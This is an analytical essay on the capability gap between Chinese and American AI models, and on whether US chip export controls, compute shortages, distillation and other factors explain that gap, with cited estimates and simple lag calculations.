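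Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier analysis. But they also found an average gap of 8 points, which they compare to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out more than eight months apart, and 8 points of progress usually takes about seven months, so the same data can support a lag of four months or nearly twice that.

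A model's lag is smallest on the day it is released. A lab that releases a model five months behind and then nothing for six months ends up eleven months behind. Other Chinese labs may release something better in the meantime, which keeps the national lag lower. But people familiar with Moonshot predicted a longer interval between its Kimi models, which would add directly to that company's lag.

### Why the tests disagree

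There are at least three estimates of how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as capable as models released two months earlier, according to CAISI (2026). CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's statement in its own paper that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI's own tests put it eight months behind.

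The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. V4-Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics tests that are too easy to separate it from GPT-5.5, which scored 96 to 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On puzzles from a dataset that isn't public, the scores were 46 and 79.

A lab can train for public tests, deliberately or not, but it has much less chance to train for private ones. GLM-5.2 showed a similar gap between its developer's claims and outside results. Zhipu placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. In hacking, it was about level with Opus 4.6, which put it only four months behind.

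CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which helps protect against bias. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules. It also capped the number of tokens each model could use on long tasks, which could hurt Chinese models because they often need more tokens to get the same result. Independent researchers can't rerun the private tests, so it is hard to tell how much either one affected the results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months, which is close to the estimates based on Epoch's index.

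The index from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, shows a much smaller lag for Chinese models. scaling01 points out that 58 percent of the index comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese labs have concentrated on. Early results for K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, were below those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while those on Epoch's index never cross.

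Preliminary tests of K3 by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute covered only hacking. They put it above GLM-5.2.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October.

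The fall within Bloomberg's series is probably real, since GLM-5.2 came out in June. But a percentage gap doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. Two models that score 96 and 99 percent on an easy test are 3 percentage points apart, even if the better one is a year ahead on hard problems.

### How much time a compute gap buys

China was only months behind despite having six to fourteen times less compute, mainly because effective compute grows exponentially. A large ratio therefore corresponds to a fairly short time.

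Suppose an American lab trains a model with r times as much compute as a Chinese lab has. Each year, the compute that the Chinese lab puts into its largest run grows by a factor g, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor e. If both labs have equally good methods, the Chinese lab matches the American model after

months = 12 × ln(r) ÷ ln(g × e)

The online reference *Compute & Hardware*, citing Epoch's research, reports that training efficiency doubles every 8 months (range 5 to 14), which means it grows about 2.8-fold a year. Moonshot claims that K3 is 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2, released a year earlier. That implies a doubling every nine months, close to Epoch's estimate.

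For g, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. McGuire says the compute for the largest training runs has grown faster, by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. The table gives the resulting lag in months.

| American advantage in compute | Chinese lab's compute doesn't grow | Grows 2.5 times a year | Grows 4.2 times a year |
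|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 times | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 times | 22 | 12 | 9 |
| 14 times | 30 | 16 | 13 |

The sevenfold compute advantage in the customs data should therefore give a lead of about a year if Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or 9 to 15 months across the full range for efficiency. The measured lag of four to eight months corresponds to an advantage of only two- to fivefold.

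This is partly because no lab trains a model on a whole country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs a critical mass of chips rather than parity, and that it has enough to match training clusters of about 100,000 chips, such as xAI's in Memphis. On paper, Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill about nine such clusters. But CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030.

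Comparing individual training runs is more informative, though the figures for American models are guesses. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about six times the estimate given earlier for V4-Pro's pretraining. The formula predicts a lag of 9 to 11 months, and CAISI measured a lag of eight months.

The formula fits other pairs badly. Moonshot's K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, an eleventh of GPT-5's total, and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index to GPT-5's 150. The formula predicts a lag of 12 to 15 months, but K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. Allowing for its slightly lower score adds only a month and a half to the lag. K2.5 also scored higher than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used perhaps 86 times as much compute. A lab can use a lot of compute inefficiently, or use it on abilities that the index doesn't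 measure.

Chinese labs also have advantages that the formula leaves out. They can see which abilities are possible before they try to build them, share methods with one another, and train on the answers of American models. scaling01 notes that since about August 2025, Chinese labs have improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than American ones, which is hard to explain by their own compute. Distillation and training towards well-known tests are two possible reasons, but nobody outside the labs knows how much each contributed.

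Measured lags can also be too short, because they count only models that the public can use. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April, with access for selected partners. scaling01 estimates that Chinese models will match it around March 2027, eleven months after the announcement, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. That lag is much closer to what the compute ratio predicts.

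A lag in months also doesn't measure how many users a country's companies can serve. An American company and a Chinese one may have equally good models while only one has enough chips to sell access to everyone who wants it.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the lag would grow if the compute gap widened. Each doubling of the American compute advantage adds about four months if Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or eight if it stops growing. If American training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year while Chinese ones grew 2.5-fold, the lag would increase by about three months every year. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The American advantage would have to roughly double for the lag to grow from K3's five months to nine.

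## Whether the export controls were the main limit

Chinese labs had much less compute than their American rivals, and their models arrived some months later. People who accept both facts still disagree about whether the US export controls were the main reason.

### The case that the controls bind

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the American lead rests on access to computing power alone, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and the best chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories, so McGuire takes Huawei's small output as "evidence that the controls are working". He calculated in December 2025 that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than its own factories could make until 2028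 or 2029.

In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to a US Senate committee, David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, said that Chinese AI executives complain about shortages, their government complains about the controls, and brokers go to great lengths to smuggle chips. He called these "signs of a policy that is biting".

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's mix of chips showed the controls were working. He wrote that some of the chips weren't banned yet, some had arrived before a ban and some were probably smuggled. Without the controls, he would have expected a full fleet of H100s. But he was mainly concerned with the future, when he thought the most powerful AI would need millions of chips. In a passage quoted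 by 404 Media, he calls well-enforced controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips". If he is right, a good model trained on 2,048 H800s doesn't show that the controls failed, since they can't realistically stop a run that small.

### The case that they backfired

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary by John Villasenor, argues instead that companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently. In his account, DeepSeek's engineers couldn't rely on buying more chips, so they found ways to train a good model with less computing power. "Scarcity fosters innovation," he writes. He thinks China will inevitably learn to make leading chips too, and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods.

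Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he stepped down in November 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*, 2026), was more worried about Huawei. He told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls were "a failure" and had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster (Fortune, 2025). He argued that customers who can't get the best chip buy the second best. By his figures, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years (DW). Each sale that moves to Huawei helps pay for its next chip and gives programmers a reason to learn its software.

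### The case that they were late and leaky

In a report for CSIS, Gregory Allen accepts that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failed controls, but he blames the first version of the controls, which let Nvidia sell the H800 for a year. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) likewise called for "smarter" controls. Villasenor cites the black market and the remote use of chips abroad as reasons to doubt the whole approach, while Allen thinks such leaks should be repaired.

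The export controls had several gaps. *Silent Saboteurs*, a paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that the press revealed planned limits on high-bandwidth memory six months before they took effect in December 2024, which gave Huawei time to build a stockpile. Feith describes another gap, which opened in May 2025 when the US government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. For about a year, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy whole servers of Blackwell chips.

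Allen thinks the policy can succeed only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. Even then, he expects the controls to "at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

These leaks weaken the claim that the controls already explain much of the lag, because chips that get through don't slow Chinese developers down. Feith makes both arguments in the same testimony. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot came within about five months of the best American models partly because the controls did not stop it from renting chips abroad.

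### The case for money, talent and Beijing

Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that DeepSeek was unusual even in China. It was under no pressure to make money and had run its own data centre since about 2019. It hired young researchers, who could test an idea without waiting two weeks for chips. Other Chinese labs faced the same American rules and did less well, so talent and organisation matter, and may also explain part of the gap between Chinese and American labs.

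Xu also said that Chinese venture capital firms had no interest in funding a project as idealistic as DeepSeek. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, added that China had a "weird chip surplus", with many chips held by local governments and big technology companies. A lab could therefore be short of chips while other organizations in the country had plenty. But Xu thought that even with $100 billion, DeepSeek would have trouble building a large cluster, partly because of the export controls.

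McGuire, by contrast, thinks Chinese cloud companies spent less on AI data centres mainly because they couldn't get the chips to put in them. Their American competitors were investing seven times as much.

Both accounts can be right for different years. Liang failed to interest venture capital firms in DeepSeek in 2023, and in 2024 he attributed a fourfold handicap to methods rather than chips. By autumn 2026, money was no longer the main limit for Moonshot, which was considering a $5 billion share sale, or for three internet companies that had ordered more than $35 billion worth of the weaker Nvidia cards that the rules still allow.

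McGuire thought that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That was plausible in December 2025, when Washington had just approved the H200. It is less plausible now that Beijing has held back the H200 as well, unless Beijing is waiting for Blackwells. Feith suggests that Beijing may want to force Chinese labs onto Huawei's chips, or that Chinese companies may already have been getting better chips through smuggling and overseas data centres. If they were already getting better chips, Beijing's refusal did the labs little harm until November 2026, when the new US rule made renting abroad much harder.

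### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

The controls backfired on models only if Chinese labs improved their methods faster than they would have with plenty of chips. Allen doubts this, because every leading AI company has a strong financial incentive to save compute, and High-Flyer was already obsessed with efficiency before the controls. Its cheap 2021 A100 cluster supports his view.

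CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was seven to ten months older than DeepSeek's V3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend implies that an equally good model would have cost $12 million to $16 million by the time DeepSeek trained V3. DeepSeek put V3's final run at $5.6 million, between a third and a half as much, though Amodei considered Sonnet the better model. On these assumptions, DeepSeek was ahead of the trend by a factor of less than three, which is impressive but far from the hundredfold saving that some headlines implied.

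Meta's case is better evidence for Villasenor's argument. The company had far more chips than DeepSeek, and its Llama 3.1 405B needed about ten times as much computation per token as DeepSeek's V3. Having plenty of chips can evidently make a company less careful with them.

If scarcity speeds up innovation, Chinese methods should also have improved faster than the worldwide trend after the controls tightened in October 2023. Moonshot's claimed gain in training efficiency from K2 to K3 was slightly below that trend, though this is only one company's account of one year. Still, the shortage probably affected which problems Chinese engineers worked on more than how fast their methods improved. The clearest example is DeepSeek, which trained V3 without tensor parallelism because of the H800's slow links.

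More efficient training also doesn't necessarily close the gap between a poorer lab and a richer one. In Amodei's example, a model that costs $10 million to train might solve 40 percent of a set of coding tasks, and one that costs $100 million might solve 60 percent. A method that makes training ten times cheaper lets the poorer lab reach 60 percent for $10 million. But the richer lab can use the same method, still spend $100 million, and get a better model. CSIS quotes Amodei as saying that companies' savings end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models". DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of theirs secret.

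The backfire argument is stronger when users need only a good enough model. *Silent Saboteurs* puts the price of using R1 at about 4 percent of that of OpenAI's o1, the model R1 resembled most. The low price helped R1 spread around the world, whether or not DeepSeek was catching up.

### What Chinese labs might have built without the controls

Allen mainly objects that the backfire argument leaves out how much further China might have got without the controls. He thinks it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead. Before 2022, China's leading companies produced more AI patents than their American rivals, published nearly as many highly cited papers and spent nearly as much on data centres.

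American designers sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s from 2022 to 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented about 1.9 million of these and got another 0.9 million from Chinese designers. McGuire reports that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The table gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if Chinese companies had used various shares of the American chips, with the number of Chinese chips unchanged. The last column uses the previous section's formula for the lag, with Chinese compute assumed to grow 2.5 times a year and methods to improve 2.8 times a year.

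| Chinese share of American chips | Compute in the rest of the world, relative to China's | Reduction in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, roughly the actual share | 6 times | none |
| 15% | 4.4 times | 2 months |
| 20% | 3.3 times | 4 months |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 6 months |

At the old share, the controls would account for four to six months of the measured lag, which averages seven months. But the formula predicts a lag of almost a year for the actual ratio, which suggests it overstates the effect, so the true effect may be closer to three months.

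China's share might also have fallen without any controls, because American spending on AI grew enormously after ChatGPT. Even McGuire's three million H200s would have been only 9 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, measured in computing power. If Chinese companies would have wanted only a tenth of the American chips without the controls, then the controls raised their costs without reducing their total compute, because smuggling and renting had already given them about that much by the end of 2025. Allen's suggestion that China might have been ahead looks unlikely, because the rest of the world has at least 2.5 times as much compute in every row.

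The calculation does account for another of Allen's points, that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it. Any chip that China didn't get went to another customer, usually in the United States. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison said that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for more chips at a dinner.

Something similar seems to have happened with rented chips in November 2026. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia approached American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. Rental prices change for other reasons too, but one would expect them to fall if Chinese customers had to leave.

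### How far to trust the people who describe the shortage

McGuire and Feith both rely on statements by Chinese executives, who have reasons to stress a shortage of chips. A shortage can excuse a disappointing model or slower growth, and it can justify a request for money, as when Liang spoke to investors about DeepSeek's lack of compute. Blaming Washington is also much safer in China than blaming Beijing. In their best-known remarks on the shortage, Liang, Alibaba's Eddie Wu and Tencent's Martin Lau don't mention Beijing's limits on importing Nvidia chips.

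Labs can also have reasons to hide chips, as DeepSeek would if it had trained on banned H100s. Exaggerating a shortage or hiding chips makes a lab look more constrained and more efficient than it is.

American companies complain about chip shortages too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2025 that the company would have to limit the use of GPT-4.5 because it didn't have enough GPUs, according to CSIS. Chinese companies would therefore have some complaints even without export controls.

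Li Guojie of the Chinese Academy of Engineering is a more neutral witness because he wasn't speaking for an AI company. He said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's success didn't make computing power any less necessary, and that the American blockade kept China from the most advanced chipmaking processes. Prices are better evidence than any statement. Chinese buyers paid large premiums for smuggled servers and, by 2026, for H200s. These premiums show that the buyers valued extra chips highly, but not how much better their models would have been with more chips.

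The Western participants have interests too. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), a Reuters story, links Huang's use of the word "failure" to billions of dollars in lost American sales, and describes his comments as aimed at the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, agreed with Huang about the controls but described him to Fortune (2025) as "10% politician, 90% CEO".

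Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) points out that delays in China give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their professional customers.

Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors and says that donations don't influence its authors. These donors have mixed interests in any case, because they compete with Chinese AI companies but some also sell cloud services in countries that the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted.

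### The H20 ban as a test

The United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed its decision in July. If H20 access had been the main limit on Chinese labs, their models should have fallen further behind over the following months.

There is little sign that the export controls were the main limit. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, after training it on H800s. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek lagged by roughly the same amount in December 2025 as in May. Even if the lag grew a little, DeepSeek's reported trouble training on Huawei's chips could explain it as well as the controls could.

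The H20 ban is a weak test of whether export controls were the main limit, though. It lasted only about three months, companies had bought large numbers of H20s just before it, and new chips take time to install. Sales barely resumed after the ban ended because Beijing discouraged buyers, so there was no recovery to compare with the ban.

The H20 was also mainly a chip for serving users and generating attempts in reinforcement learning, so a shortage would probably have limited how many customers Chinese cloud companies could serve before it affected models' test scores. Alibaba had a growing backlog of cloud orders by November 2025, but Wu attributed it to a worldwide shortage of components.

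### November 2026: fewer chips and less distillation

Distillation can replace a large amount of compute, especially on hard tasks. If a lab's own model solves a task once in 100 attempts and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt, one correct attempt takes an average of 5 million tokens, or about 16 hours on a single H800 at the speed DeepSeek achieved with R1-Zero. If a stronger model solves the task half the time, the lab needs only about 100,000 tokens, and the stronger model's owner supplies the chips.

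American companies have complained about distillation for years. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. CSIS considers the evidence "quite strong" because DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT when asked. But the web has been full of ChatGPT's answers since 2022, so a model could also learn to say this from ordinary training text. Allen compares distillation to making generic medicines. If copying a model costs far less than developing one, companies have less reason to pay for the research, and drug companies at least have patents to protect theirs.

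By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had become much better at blocking distillation. Constantin, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta. The US rule on overseas data centres took effect soon after the blocking began to work. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the blocking and the rule as a simultaneous attack on methods that Chinese labs had long relied on.

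The order of events helps a little to separate the causes. Reuters' sources say the safeguards against distillation have already slowed Chinese labs and the chip rule could delay them further. The rule came too late to explain why Zhipu's GLM-5.5 wasn't ready in November, but it could explain a delay into 2027. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research puts more of the blame on chips, according to EconoTimes. Tencent's president attributed the delay to the company's next model to the new rule, which supports her view.

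It may be impossible to assign each cause a share of the delays, because a lab that loses either distillation or rented chips needs the other more. Comparing labs could help, since Moonshot depends on rented chips, while DeepSeek has its own data centre and Alibaba can also use its own chips. If Moonshot slows down much more than the other two, the loss of rented chips is the likelier cause. If all three slow down about equally, the likelier cause is blocked distillation.

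### Training, serving and Chinese chipmaking

Allen's account fits training best. Chinese labs trained on H800s while they could legally buy them, and later on Blackwell chips that they rented abroad or, according to anonymous reports, obtained from smugglers. Until November 2026, the controls mostly made large training runs more expensive and difficult rather than preventing them.

It is less clear whether the controls limited serving. After releasing R1, DeepSeek had widespread outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it lacked capacity and cites this as evidence that the controls worked. That inference is doubtful because the H20, a good chip for serving, was still legal to sell to China. DeepSeek also soon reopened sign-ups, which suggests that it had mainly underestimated demand. The controls better explain shortages after April 2025,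 though Beijing's import limits also contributed by 2026.

The controls affect Chinese chipmaking in two opposite ways. Banning Nvidia's chips sends customers to Huawei, while restrictions on machinery and memory limit how much Huawei can make for them. The Institute for Progress, cited by Feith, expects Huawei's output in 2026 to equal 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, about 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million for the United States. Some buyers already wait more than a year for Chinese chips. Extra customers therefore can't raise Huawei's output much now, but they give it money and a reason to expand.

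Huang was probably right that bans move customers to Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies spent $4.6 billion on H20s in the quarter before the ban took full effect, even though Huawei's chips were already on sale. Feith replies that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway, and points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without any comparable American controls. That is a good answer to the claim that the controls caused China's drive to make its own chips, but not to the claim that they sped it up. *Silent Saboteurs* argues that by early 2025 US policymakers had accepted faster self-reliance as a drawback of the controls.

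Reports of Huawei's progress are mixed. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told state media in June 2025 that Chinese chips were one generation behind Nvidia's, according to Fortune. He had told President Xi Jinping in February that China would be more than 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Ren has an interest in sounding confident. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported around the same time that the share of Ascend chips SMIC produced that worked had risen from 20 to 40 percent in a year, which would still leave more than half defective.

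The strongest remaining argument that the controls backfired is that they encourage Chinese labs to depend less on Nvidia's software. DeepSeek and Huawei now work together to adapt models and software libraries to Huawei's Ascend chips, partly because Nvidia's chips became hard to obtain reliably and partly because Beijing wants them to. This work adds little to China's computing power while Huawei can make so few chips. But if Huawei eventually makes enough, Chinese labs will have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington lifts every control.
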